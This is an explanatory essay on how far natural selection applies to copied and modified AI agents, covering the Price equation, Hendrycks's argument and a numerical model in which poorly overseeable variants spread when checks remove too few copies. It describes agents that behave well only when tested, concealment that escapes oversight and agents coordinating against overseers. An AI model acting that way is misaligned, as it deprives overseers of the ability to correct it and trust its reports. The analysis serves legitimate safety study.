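# How far evolutionary reasoning applies to AI agents that copy, coordinate and modify themselves

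## Natural selection and the AI populations it could act on

Natural selection is change in a population that occurs because heritable differences affect how many descendants its members leave. Charles Darwin proposed the idea in 1859 to explain how species change, and biology remains its main use. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich trace its application to machines back to 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler speculated that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

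AI agents are a recent candidate for natural selection. An AI agent is a program built around a trained model, usually a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as running code, searching the web and sending messages, while a person checks only some of the steps. Companies run many copies of the same agent, release altered versions, retire some and build on others. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that competition among AI systems meets the conditions for natural selection and will tend to favour selfish systems. Boudry and Friederich reply that meeting the minimal conditions shows much less than he thinks.

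The population in this dispute consists of whole agents, which people or other agents copy, alter and discard. A separate literature compares training a single neural network with human evolution. It concerns whether a network will depart from its training objective, as people have departed from having as many children as possible.

### Three conditions

Most discussions start from Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, where the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles. In the form that later writers prefer, they are:

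1. Variation: members of the population differ from one another.
2. Heredity: descendants tend to resemble their parents more than they resemble the rest of the population.
3. Differential reproduction: some kinds leave more descendants than others.

The 1970 wording was stricter about heredity, because it required fitness itself to pass from parent to offspring. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) uses a simple example to argue that a heritable trait is enough. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and height is heritable. Average height rises in the next generation even if height no longer affects reproduction by then.

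The logic of natural selection does not depend on DNA or life. Heredity requires only a correlation between parent and offspring, and Lewontin pointed out that cultural inheritance could supply it as well as genes do. His best example was an experiment on RNA molecules, which are not alive. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues had mixed the chemical building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it, then added a single RNA molecule as a template. Copying mistakes produced mutants, and some of the mutants copied faster and took over the mixture. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying, which gave it an advantage only when that chemical was present. The mutant then doubled every 2.0 minutes, against 4.1 minutes for the original type, while without the chemical both doubled every minute.

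Selection does not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. Likewise, abundant computing power would not by itself stop selection among AI agents.

Godfrey-Smith's list omits two more things that people often assume about natural selection. First, he does not require variation to be random. Selection can act on changes that someone intended as improvements, although it may then explain less of the result. Second, he does not separate natural from artificial selection, because he thinks the distinction has no theoretical importance within biology. So the fact that people design AI agents and choose which ones to keep does not by itself show that natural selection is absent. Whether it makes natural selection weak or uninteresting is a harder question, and a matter of degree.

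Do AI systems meet the conditions at all? For published models there is some direct evidence. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them, and used the links that developers record between a model and the model they adapted it from to draw family trees. Models from the same family resembled each other more than models paired at random, which is what heredity in the comparative sense requires. (The resemblance was mostly in descriptive data such as licence, language and task. That is some distance from showing that behaviour runs in families.)

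The trees also show very unequal reproduction. One IBM language model had 146 recorded derivatives over five generations. Only two of its eighteen direct children had children of their own, and those two left very different numbers of descendants. Such inequality counts as selection only if a heritable difference accounts for part of it, because a model can also leave many descendants through luck or good timing.

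Of the conditions for natural selection, variation is the one software can most easily fail to meet. Computers copy files exactly, and selection cannot act on a population of identical copies. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) tests whether a language model can reproduce itself with heritable variation. It reports that selection improved how well the model replicated, and that a lineage stops evolving once it copies itself perfectly.

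### Fitness

Fitness is the number of copies or descendants a variant leaves. The everyday sense of health, strength or quality is misleading here, as is the phrase "survival of the fittest", which suggests that selection rewards merit.

Relative numbers are the useful ones for comparisons within a population. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) defines fitness as the relative growth of a lineage, which is its share of the population afterwards divided by its share before. A lineage that goes from 10% to 20% has a fitness of 2, whether the whole population grew or shrank. Biologists often use the expected value of this ratio over the possible outcomes to keep luck out of the measure.

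How quickly individuals reproduce matters as well as how many offspring they have. In one of Godfrey-Smith's cases, individuals of two types each split into exactly two, but one type splits every day and the other every two days. After ten days, a single founder of the fast type has 1,024 descendants and a founder of the slow type has 32. An agent version that its developers revise and relaunch weekly could outgrow one they revise and relaunch monthly in the same way.

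An AI agent's usefulness to people is different from its fitness. The two often correlate, because people pay for useful agents and the money buys more copies, but one can increase without the other. In Harris's (2026) model, from *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, a program's fitness is the computing power that people allocate to its descendants, and its value to people is a separate function that may or may not correlate with fitness.

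A model can be widely copied without being among the most intelligent. When Laufer and colleagues took their snapshot, the most downloaded model on Hugging Face was a filter that detects explicit images, and the model with the most recorded children was the image generator FLUX.1-dev. Neither was a candidate for the most intelligent system of its day. Because downloads and recorded children rank models differently, anyone who talks about a model's fitness has to say which kind of copy they are counting.

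Natural selection does not require intention. It acted on the RNA in Spiegelman's test tubes, which had no intention of spreading. An agent that tried and failed to copy itself to a rented server would gain no fitness from the attempt, while one that a phone maker installed by default would gain a great deal without trying to spread.

### The Price equation

In the early 1970s George Price, a chemist who had taken up evolutionary theory, found a way to write down how much of a change in a population is due to selection. Take any trait that has a numerical value $z$. The change in its average from parents to offspring is

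$$\Delta \bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

where $w$ is relative fitness and $\Delta z$ is the difference between a parent's value and the average value among its offspring.

The selection term, $\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)$, is the covariance between fitness and the trait. It is positive when members with more of the trait leave more descendants, negative when they leave fewer, and zero when the trait and the number of descendants are unrelated. The transmission term, $\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$, is the average change in the trait from parent to offspring, weighted by each parent's number of descendants. It is zero if offspring match their parents on average.

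The offspring average is the sum, over all parents, of each parent's original share times $w(z + \Delta z)$. Subtracting the parents' average leaves $\mathrm{E}(wz) - \mathrm{E}(z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$. Relative fitness $w$ averages 1, so $\mathrm{E}(z)$ equals $\mathrm{E}(w)\mathrm{E}(z)$, and the first two terms are the covariance of $w$ and $z$.

For example, if 50 of 100 agents carry a trait, and carriers leave two copies each while the others leave one, 100 of the 150 descendants will come from carriers. If every descendant keeps its parent's trait, the carriers' share rises from 50% to 67%.

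Suppose instead that only 60% of the carriers' descendants keep the trait, and that non-carriers never acquire it. Then 60 of the 150 descendants carry it and the share falls to 40%, even though carriers still leave twice as many copies as non-carriers. In the equation, carriers have $z = 1$ and a relative fitness of 4/3 (two copies against an average of 1.5), and non-carriers have $z = 0$ and a relative fitness of 2/3. The table gives both terms at three levels of copying fidelity.

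| Carriers' descendants that keep the trait | Selection term | Transmission term | New share of carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +16.7 points | 0 | 66.7% |
| 75% | +16.7 points | −16.7 points | 50% |
| 60% | +16.7 points | −26.7 points | 40% |

At 75% fidelity, the two terms cancel and the share of the population with the trait stays at half. Below 75%, the trait becomes less common despite its twofold advantage in copying, because too few copies inherit it.

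If the rules stay the same over many generations, the trait's share at 60% fidelity falls from 40% to 34% to 31% and eventually levels off at 20%, because carriers gain more from their advantage when they are rare. With a twofold copying advantage, the trait disappears only if fidelity is 50% or lower. In this simple model, a rare trait can persist when its copying advantage multiplied by its fidelity is greater than one.

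Philosophers have used the same effect to raise a puzzle about the three conditions. Godfrey-Smith discusses an example from Robert Brandon in which twelve individuals each have one of three levels of wealth. Wealthier individuals tend to have more offspring, and wealth is strongly heritable (0.74, where 1 means that differences between parents reappear in full among their offspring). But offspring tend to be somewhat poorer than their parents, so the next generation has exactly the same mix of wealth, even though variation, heredity and differential reproduction are all present. Godfrey-Smith concludes that the three conditions are a good approximation that ignores some possibilities, including biased inheritance.

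The transmission term can also make a trait more common. If all 100 agents leave the same number of copies, and developers add the trait to a fifth of the non-carriers' descendants, the share of carriers rises from 50% to 60% with a selection term of zero. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, describes the transmission term as including every evolutionary process other than selection, so a trait may be spreading among AI agents entirely because people are adding it.

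The equation is an identity, true by definition for any two populations that someone has matched as parents and offspring. It therefore predicts nothing, and some critics call it empty for that reason. Gardner defends it as a definition of selection that holds in any setting, biological or not. For AI agents, its practical value is that it makes us ask separately whether agents with a given trait leave more copies and whether those copies keep the trait.

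### What there is to copy in an AI agent

Unlike an animal, which reproduces as a whole, an agent is made of parts, and people can copy some without copying others. A *variant* is a version of an agent that differs from others in weights, code, instructions or memory. An *instance* is one running copy of an agent. A *lineage* is a variant together with everything copied or built from it.

| Part | How it multiplies | What a "generation" could mean |
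|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers a model learned in training) | Somebody copies the file, trains it further, or trains a successor | One round of further training, or one model release |
| Surrounding code (the program that gives the model its tools, permissions and inputs) | Developers reuse or modify it | One software version |
| Instructions (the standing text that tells the model its role and rules) | People or agents paste, edit or rewrite them | One revision |
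| Stored memory (notes and past conversations) | An operator or an agent passes a saved copy to another instance | One saved copy passed on |
| Running instances | A user, a company or another agent launches more | One launch, which may last minutes |

The traits that survive copying depend on which parts of the agent are copied. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call this the copying problem in *How to Count AIs*. Someone who duplicates an agent may take the weights alone, the weights with the instructions, or the entire conversation so far. A habit that comes from the weights passes to every exact copy of them, but a habit that the agent picked up last week and wrote into its notes is lost when an operator starts a new instance with an empty memory. The 60% fidelity in the worked example could therefore arise without any copying errors if four in ten new instances started without the old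 notes.

It also helps to separate what gets copied from what does the work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes the standard terms: a replicator makes copies of itself, and an interactor interacts as a whole with its environment, which makes replicators succeed or fail. For an AI agent, the weights and instructions correspond to the replicator, and a running instance corresponds to the interactor. A customer who likes how an instance behaves renews the contract, and the company then launches more instances from the same weights and instructions.

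Researchers have not agreed on the unit that selection acts on. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) treats an instance as the individual and the instances carried into the next cycle as its offspring. It estimates that there are currently 25 to 120 AI generations per human generation. If a human generation lasts 25 to 30 years, that is one AI generation every two and a half to fourteen months, which looks much closer to how often models are released than to how often instances are launched. In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) works with lineages of whole models, and his results depend on stated assumptions of heredity, variation and selection. The entry for "variant" in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) covers both modified models and modified agents.

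Whether a population of agents has changed depends on what is counted. If a company launches a million more instances of an unchanged agent, the population of instances grows by a million, but the number of model variants stays the same. When an operator shuts down every instance that fails a test, the mix of types changes although nothing has reproduced. Godfrey-Smith considers the biological equivalent, a population in which disease kills one type faster than another, and concludes that such culling is part of natural selection but is not enough by itself. Culling agents becomes natural selection when the next agents are derived from the survivors.

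It is also unclear where a variant ends. Arbel and colleagues describe an agent that receives new weights, then altered instructions, then a fresh context, until none of the original parts is left. Users may still treat it as the same agent, but a biologist would have trouble saying how many generations had passed or what its parent was.

### Overseeability

The most important trait in the dispute over AI agents is *overseeability*, the degree to which people and their tools can observe, understand, correct and stop an agent. A company may have some of these abilities without the others. For example, it may be able to read every message an agent sends and switch the agent off immediately, but have no idea why the agent sent those messages.

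Many ordinary traits, such as thin documentation, make AI agents harder to oversee without anyone intending to deceive. Developers on Hugging Face describe a model in a model card, which can cover its uses, performance and risks. When Laufer and colleagues compared parent models with the child models derived from them, the child's card was on average about 5,000 characters shorter, roughly half the parent's length. About 30% of derivative models had cards with wording that marks automatically generated text. Most of the people who adapted these models were probably just saving effort, but anyone who later needs to know what such a model does has less information.

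A second example is handing work to instances that exist only as long as the task does. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household in 2030 that accepts its agent's offer to speed up a slow internet connection. The agent launches seventeen copies of itself and brings in a group of small, cheap agents from another developer, and during this process the home network starts using a defence contractor's access point. When the FBI calls three months later, the small agents no longer exist. None of the agents in this scenario set out to hide, but investigators cannot question or correct an instance that has ended, or recover information it did not record.

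In the Price equation, a drop in model card length between parent and child belongs to the transmission term, so the shrinking cards are not by themselves evidence of selection against overseeability. Selection would require models with thin cards to leave more descendants than models with full ones, and comparing parents with their own children does not test this. In the same data, models with no card were far more common among those with no recorded relatives. This is only weak evidence that selection runs the other way, since a developer who writes no card may also not record where the model came from.

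## The argument that selection favours agents that are harder to oversee

The argument comes from Hendrycks (2023), *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, a long paper for a general audience by the director of the Center for AI Safety. He also wrote a magazine version for *Time*, *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (2023), and covers the subject in his textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. His own outline has two parts: natural selection gives rise to selfish behaviour, and natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. With the steps in between written out, there are five premises and a conclusion:

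1. Competition: companies and armies compete, which pushes them to adopt the most effective AI agents and to supervise them less.
2. Variation: there will be many agents, and they will differ from one another.
3. Retention: people or other agents will copy, modify or imitate the successful ones, so later agents will resemble earlier ones.
4. Selection: some kinds of agent will therefore spread faster than others, and this will do more than designers' intentions to settle which agents gain influence.
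5. Selfishness: natural selection tends to favour selfish conduct.
6. Conclusion: the most influential agents will tend to behave selfishly.

Lewontin's three conditions establish that selection occurs, which is only part of premise 4. Whether selection outweighs developers' intentions depends on how strong it is. Hendrycks accepts this, treating the existence of selection as settled and its strength as a matter of degree. He expects selection to be strong if agents adapt quickly, differ widely and face intense competition, but he measures none of these.

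### His support for the premises

Hendrycks supports the competition part of the argument mainly with a fictional story. Companies give AI agents small jobs, such as writing emails, and check the results carefully. After months without needing to correct anything, they stop checking to save time. Later they give the agents open-ended goals, bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. The *Time* version follows one chief executive who loosens supervision in this way and sees more cautious companies fall behind.

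Hendrycks contrasts this with an optimistic story, in which a single trustworthy laboratory discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it at a price that gives others little reason to develop their own. Its researchers' good intentions then shape nearly every such agent in the world. He considers this highly improbable, but it shows that his argument would fail if there were one careful developer and no rivals, because selection would have little to act on.

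He also points to the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. Neural networks later displaced such programs because they perform better and handle more tasks, although even their makers do not fully understand how they reach their answers. This history is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but weaker evidence for natural selection, since much of the change came from researchers deliberately switching to a better method.

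Hendrycks argues that agents will vary because customers want different things. An army and an advertising firm will not want the same agent, and several specialised agents can work in parallel. He adds that groups of differing models tend to be more accurate than single models, which gives developers a reason to keep more than one. None of this shows that agents will differ in how easy they are to oversee. His prediction that some companies will replace the rule "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law" is more relevant, because two agents with the same weights could then differ in this respect.

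Hendrycks counts any similarity between one generation and the next as retention. Even when developers train a model from scratch, they usually reuse architectures, data and training environments from earlier models. He compares this with how Microsoft eventually built its Edge browser on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. But we cannot predict from some similarity alone which traits will spread, because imperfect copying can cancel a trait's advantage. The argument needs the stricter version in Hendrycks's appendix, which requires that inheritance be free of systematic bias and that the trait itself cause some of the difference in copying.

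He lists traits that could help an agent spread, including being useful and merely appearing useful. An agent deeply embedded in a company's daily operations will survive longer than one that staff can easily switch off, and an agent that acquires money or influence can do more for its owner and so be adopted more widely.

People will do much of the choosing, at least at first. Hendrycks replies that their choices count as natural selection when competition forces them, and on this view "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". That makes selection easy to find in the AI industry but leaves open which traits competition rewards. For example, a bank under pressure from its rivals might well choose the agent that is easiest to audit.

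The premise about selfishness draws on biology. Male lions often kill cubs that other males fathered, because the mother is then ready to mate again sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long in such a population. Cooperation does evolve among animals, but Hendrycks argues that the usual mechanisms would not protect people from AI agents:

- Reciprocity, or helping others who will return the favour, lasts only while people have something to offer in return.
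- Kin selection favours helping relatives, and AI agents have far more in common with one another than with us.
- Group selection favours groups whose members cooperate, but a group of AI agents may do better without people in it.

He also considers whether more intelligent agents would become more moral. That would protect people only if moral truths exist, reason can find them, those truths are good for people, and agents act on them. He thinks relying on all of this would be folly.

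The argument depends heavily on what "selfish" means. Hendrycks defines selfish behaviour as behaviour that increases an agent's own propagation, or that of agents like it, often at the expense of others. An AI that automates a task and leaves someone unemployed can qualify, even if it has no idea what a person is. The definition would also cover spreadsheet software that replaced bookkeepers. This breadth makes the conclusion easier to establish, but also less alarming. To show that selfish agents would be catastrophic, Hendrycks needs a narrower definition that covers agents that deceive people, resist being switched off or take power, and general facts about selection do not show that selection will favour these traits.

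### Remedies

Hendrycks does not think any single safeguard would be enough. He recommends layers of them, so that one catches what another misses.

Some safeguards act on the agents directly. Developers could train agents to weigh several moral theories against each other, as a parliament weighs the views of its parties. They could add an "artificial conscience", a separate module that blocks harmful actions before the agent takes them. They could also use automated tools to search an agent's neural network for hidden behaviour.

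Other proposals are institutional. He wants AI regulation to resemble aviation regulation, where an authority must approve a design before it enters service. He also proposes a coalition of AI agents, with people involved, that would restrain any agent trying to dominate the rest. He calls this coalition a Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes, and acknowledges that it could collude against people.

He concludes by calling for more safety research, no legal rights for AIs for several decades, and cooperation between companies and countries to reduce competitive pressure. The *Time* article adds that governments should pay for safety research because markets give companies little reason to. Of all these measures, cooperation does the most to remove the cause, because it weakens competition. Inspection and regulation change which agents win the competition but leave it in place.

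He is most pessimistic about fixing the problem through training rewards alone. An agent that behaves well whenever someone is testing it will earn the reward whatever it does at other times. His example is Volkswagen, whose cars passed official emissions tests because they ran software that lowered emissions during the tests and let them rise on the road.

### The narrower claim about oversight

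Hendrycks's remarks on detection contain a more modest argument that does not assume natural selection generally favours selfishness. People copy the agents that appear to succeed. Misconduct sometimes helps an agent succeed, and it counts against the agent only if somebody detects it. So among agents that misbehave, those whose misconduct is hardest to detect will leave the most copies. They will also multiply faster than honest agents if misconduct gains them more copies than they lose when it is detected.

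People can only select agents on what they observe. The central step in the argument, which Hendrycks states in his summary, is that people will copy the agents that reach their goals most effectively, including by harmful or illegal means, "as long as we do not detect their bad behavior". The textbook section *Evolutionary Pressures* makes the same point when it predicts that people will copy "useful-seeming" models more than others.

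Selection can favour agents that are harder to oversee even if the agents have no motives, selfish or otherwise. Suppose two coding agents both sometimes skip a slow safety test. One records each omission in its log, while the other has a logging fault that leaves no entry. A manager who reads the logs will retire the first agent and launch more copies of the second, which selects for concealment even though neither agent tried to hide anything.

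In the slides for his course on AI safety, Hendrycks distinguishes several levels of deception. The simplest is fixed and automatic, like camouflage, while more complex ones include misleading others by modelling what they believe. The manager's mistake requires only the simplest level. Boudry and Friederich object that an agent which hides its selfish aims to survive selection must already have those aims, so explaining its selfishness this way is circular. That objection does not apply to the narrower claim, because a logging fault can spread without any aims.

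Opacity can also spread without any misconduct, because checking agents' work takes time and money. A company that reviews less of it can charge less, win more customers and run more copies. An agent that spends no time explaining itself finishes sooner. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a later restatement of the argument, counts it as selfish behaviour when an AI helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to interpret, even though nobody has broken a rule and the developers wanted more intelligent systems.

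The same economics explains why the chief executive in the *Time* story relaxes supervision after months without an error. A bad agent can also have a clean record if nobody catches its errors. The weaker the checks have been, the less evidence a clean record provides that the agent is good, yet the executive weakens the checks further because of that record.

The evidence for this argument is mostly analogy. Volkswagen's engineers intended to deceive, so their case shows that a weak test can reward deception, but not how often concealment would arise by accident. Hendrycks also cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, because aggressive people restrain themselves when others might punish them. Neither case shows how strongly selection would favour AI agents that are harder to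 oversee.

### An illustration with numbers

A small model shows when the effect would matter. Its numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates.

Suppose operators run two variants of an agent. One keeps full records of its work. The other keeps poor records, which makes it harder to oversee, and completes 5% more work. (An agent that spends one hour in every 21 on records would gain exactly this much by stopping.) In each generation, operators copy both variants in proportion to the work they complete. Checks then remove a fraction $d$ of the copies of the variant with poor records and none of the other's.

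If $p$ is the less overseeable variant's share of the population before a generation and $p'$ its share afterwards, then

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = 1.05\,(1-d)\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Harris uses the same rule in his summary of biological evolution. Copies are exact here, so the transmission term in the Price equation is zero.

At 3% removal, the variant grows by a factor of 1.05 × 0.97 = 1.0185 per generation relative to its rival. It starts at 1% of the population, with 1 copy for every 99 of its rival, so its numbers relative to the rival must grow 99-fold for it to reach half the population. That takes ln 99 / ln 1.0185, or about 250 generations.

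| Copies removed per generation | Growth relative to the other variant | Time to go from 1% to half the population |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0500 | about 94 generations |
| 1% | 1.0395 | about 119 generations |
| 3% | 1.0185 | about 250 generations |
| 4% | 1.0080 | about 577 generations |
| 4.8% | 1.0000 | never: the share stays at 1% |
| 10% | 0.9450 | never: the share halves about every 12 generations |

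The less overseeable variant eventually takes over if the removal rate is below 1 − 1/1.05, or about 4.8%, and dies out if the rate is above that. If an operator cut removal from 10% to 3% after a long run without trouble, a variant that had been steadily declining would start to grow by less than 2% per generation, and the operator might not notice for a long time.

A removal rate of 3% could mean that operators examine one copy in five and find the problem in 15% of those. If they got no better at finding it, they would have to examine almost one copy in three to reach break-even, so the cost of checking would matter.

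Detectability has a larger effect than the 5% gain in work. A third variant might also complete 5% more work but be easier to catch, so that checks remove 10% of its copies instead of 3%. The harder-to-catch variant would outgrow it by a factor of 0.97/0.90, or nearly 8% per generation. The checks would eliminate the easier-to-catch variant while the other spread. An operator who saw fewer problems over time might conclude that the agents were improving.

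How long 250 generations would take depends on what counts as a generation. If developers revise and relaunch an agent every week, it would take just under five years. If a generation takes two and a half to fourteen months, which is closer to the pace of model releases, it would take about 50 to 290 years, and companies would have replaced the technology many times by then.

The result depends on several assumptions, the most important of which is that being less overseeable raises an agent's output. If good records help colleagues and other agents build on the work, the more overseeable variant might complete more of it, and selection would then favour that variant even without any checks.

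The model also assumes that checks remove only the copies they catch. Copies of an agent share their faults, so an operator who catches one could withdraw them all. If a variant has 100 copies and each has an independent 3% chance of being caught in a generation, checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one. An operator who responded by withdrawing the whole variant would usually stop it while it was still rare. But the operator would have to realise that the fault lies in the variant and not in one instance's notes or instructions, and be willing to withdraw a product that customers like.

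False alarms also matter because the outcome depends on the difference between the two variants' removal rates. If checks also removed 1% of the well-documented variant's copies by mistake, the break-even point would rise to 5.7%. Checks that removed both variants at the same rate would not slow the spread, however strict they were.

Inheritance has to be almost perfect too. With a relative advantage of 1.85%, a rare trait starts to disappear if more than about 1.8% of copies lose it in each generation. A trait in the weights could meet that standard under exact copying, but a habit that an agent keeps in its notes probably would not. Finally, the calculation treats the removal rate as fixed for 250 generations, so it leaves out any improvement in the checks.

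### Cowen's objection

The economist Tyler Cowen asked for a formal model in April 2023, shortly after Hendrycks's paper appeared. In the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he wondered why Hendrycks had reached such extreme conclusions by verbal argument when evolutionary biology and economics have so many formal models. Hendrycks had by then put the probability of doom above 80%.

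Cowen said a model should include the fact that, at least in the early days, people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, as they were already doing when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Few people want a ruthless assistant, so selection might favour agreeable agents for some time. He admitted that the longer-run effect is unclear.

Cowen also suggested including contracts. Economists call it a "principal-agent problem" when one party pays another to do work that it cannot fully observe. Well-chosen contract terms can often get decent work out of a self-interested agent, and Cowen saw no reason why they should not do the same with AIs for a while. If an AI did no useful work, people would stop investing in it, and it would leave fewer copies.

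Cowen was also unimpressed by Hendrycks's evidence on badly designed incentives. One example was a dog in Paris that received a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine and then began pushing children in. Another was a bounty on cobras in colonial Delhi that led people to breed them, a story Cowen thought was probably false.

The illustration partly answers his objection. It is a formal model in which human choice drives selection, because operators copy whichever variant does more work for them. It shows that an agent can please people and also escape their notice, so one that is harder to oversee can spread because its owners are happy with it.

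But the illustration assumes that owners care only about output. If some also value being able to check an agent, and this reduces copying of the less overseeable variant by 2%, that variant's relative growth at 3% removal falls from 1.0185 to 0.998, so it slowly declines. A preference that weak is easy to imagine, particularly in banks and hospitals, so the human choice Cowen points to can reverse the result.

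Contracts that impose penalties can also reverse the variant's growth. Suppose that for every copy checks remove, the variant lost one more, for example because the developer had to pay a penalty. A 3% detection rate would then have the same effect as a 6% removal rate, and the variant would decline. Hendrycks allows for this, since the successful agent he describes risks getting caught only when the fines do not exceed the profits. Penalties work only if someone detects some of the misconduct and the penalties affect whoever decides which agents to copy.

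The illustration shows that the argument is coherent and identifies the quantities it depends on, but does not supply their values. To justify a figure like 80%, Hendrycks would have to show that real agents fall on the bad side of the break-even point and stay there while people respond. Later formal work has the same limitation. Harris proves that selection favours deception as well as capability if deceiving human evaluators adds to an AI's fitness, but does not establish how much it adds in practice.

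### Which premise each objection attacks

The objection that software copies itself exactly challenges the premise of variation. Critics also point out that developers borrow parts from many sources and train replacements from scratch, which challenges the premise of retention.

Critics who emphasise foresight accept that selection occurs but deny that it explains much. If designers, or agents that design their own successors, can aim directly at an improvement, design may shape agents more than differences in copying do. This is an objection to the stronger half of the selection premise. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, for instance, models agent-directed evolution separately from Darwinian evolution.

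Boudry and Friederich use domestication to argue that selection need not produce selfishness, since breeders can select for docility, as they did with dogs. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) repeats this argument while introducing a new paper co-authored by the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry.

One objection is that the selection argument assumes competition between individual agents, which may matter less if companies can agree on limits or copies of an agent can act together. This is not necessarily reassuring, because agents could also coordinate against the people who oversee them.

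The narrower claim about oversight survives some of these objections, because people can accidentally select for concealment. It is more vulnerable to another of Boudry and Friederich's arguments, that deception could be a product of natural selection only if it built up over many generations without provoking designers into selecting effectively against it. If people improve their checks as misconduct spreads, the removal rate will not stay fixed, and the less overseeable variant may never get its 250 generations.

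## What AI agents inherit: exact copies, retrained successors and borrowed parts

A variant can spread over 250 generations only if its descendants keep the trait that helps it spread. Critics doubt that AI agents meet this requirement, for two opposite reasons. Some say software copies itself so exactly that there are no differences for selection to act on. Others say each new model inherits so little from the one before it that traits cannot accumulate. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, a 2007 essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, raises both objections about companies and microscopic machines.

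### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky responded to the claim that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics by asking how much pressure there would be. He used the Price equation with only its selection term, and noted that this form needs a correction when offspring do not straightforwardly inherit the trait.

Companies compete, go bankrupt and occasionally spin off new companies. But much of a company's character comes from its senior staff, who cannot be copied into a new company. If a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, the effects of selection fade after four generations at most and cannot accumulate any further. DNA is copied far more faithfully, with about one error per 100 million bases per generation. A gene with a 3% advantage can therefore persist for the 768 generations it needs to spread, and a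 second gene that depends on it can then arise.

A short calculation shows how much retention matters. Suppose selection shifts the average of a trait by an amount $S$ in every generation, and offspring retain a fraction $r$ of the shift that has built up so far. The shift $x$ stops growing when $x = r(x + S)$, which gives

$$x = \frac{r}{1-r}\,S$$

The shift in a trait doesn't accumulate if every generation starts from scratch. If offspring retain half of the shift, the trait never moves further than one generation of selection would move it. The limit rises to nine generations' worth at 90% retention and 99 generations' worth at 99%.

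Bankruptcy still removes incompetent companies, so the ones we see are better than average. Yudkowsky compares this to stars. We are less likely to see a star that burns out quickly, but a long-lived star does not pass on its longevity to new stars, so stars never evolve complex mechanisms for burning longer. He credits the complex features of companies mainly to the people who designed them.

Yudkowsky's example of exact copying is a nanodevice, a molecular machine that builds copies of itself. Engineers could encrypt its instructions so that changing a single bit scrambles all of them. An assembly error would then rarely pass to later generations, because each device would pass on the original instructions. He allows that some errors might still reproduce themselves, but expects them to make little difference. If an error cut the copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999, the devices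 carrying it would need about 100 million generations to double in number relative to the rest.

He concludes that evolution produces complex adaptations only when all of the following hold over many generations:

- things replicate;
- their traits vary substantially;
- their rates of reproduction vary substantially;
- the traits and the reproduction stay correlated;
- distant descendants inherit the traits accurately;
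- new individuals frequently replace a large part of the population.

One reader replied that a simple change could matter too. Suppose each self-replicating machine has a circuit that stops it from copying itself, and a mutation breaks that circuit in one machine. That machine's descendants would multiply without limit after a single step of selection.

The reply applies well to overseeability, because an agent can become harder to oversee by losing something as simple as a log entry. One software change can remove the entry, and selection then only has to spread that change. An ability to recognise investigators and mislead them would be much more complex, so unless somebody designed it, it would have to meet Yudkowsky's conditions in full.

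### When copying is exact

*Self-Replicating Language Models* argues that an AI system that reproduces by making exact copies of its own weight file can multiply but cannot evolve. In *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution*, Kruijssen (2026) writes that models trained toward the same target on the same data tend to converge, so he proposes deliberately mutating them to keep a population varied.

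Exact copying prevents new variants from arising by accident, but it does not stop selection among variants that already exist. If a company runs two different agents and copies both perfectly, every copy keeps its parent's traits, so selection between them is as effective as it can be. The variant with poor records in the earlier illustration spread this way. Selection stops once one variant has replaced the other and resumes when someone introduces a third, as developers often do by publishing altered models on Hugging Face.

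The objection is correct about instances of a single variant. Language models generate text partly at random, so two instances with the same weights, instructions and memory can behave differently. An operator might notice that one of them did especially well and launch more from the same files. In the Price equation, the selection term is then positive, but the transmission term cancels it, because the instance did well by chance and the new ones are no more likely to do so than any others. Selecting that run changes later instances only if the operator also copies something from it, such as the notes the instance wrote.

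A model can also reproduce by training a new one instead of copying itself. Arend Hintze tested this in *Self-Replicating Language Models* with a network of about 1.2 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Its "genome" was a 1,791-byte text that was both the program for training the next model and the text that model learned to reproduce. A sandbox stopped offspring from copying the parent's file.

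Hintze followed one lineage for three generations and drew 20 offspring genomes in each. Of these, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. The errors in the rest were all fatal, because nearly every byte was working code. He then added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the computer ignores. One surviving mutant had a misspelled word in a comment. All 20 of its offspring inherited the misspelling, as did all 20 offspring of one of those.

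Every model in this experiment started as an untrained network, yet the misspelling was inherited perfectly because the program and the training text were passed on. So training a model from scratch does not by itself break heredity. Hintze's models only had to memorise a single text, so the result does not show how much a large model would inherit this way. When he had a real language model with 0.6 billion parameters teach a successor, the successor learned the genome almost exactly but acquired only part of its teacher's knowledge.

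### Family trees on Hugging Face

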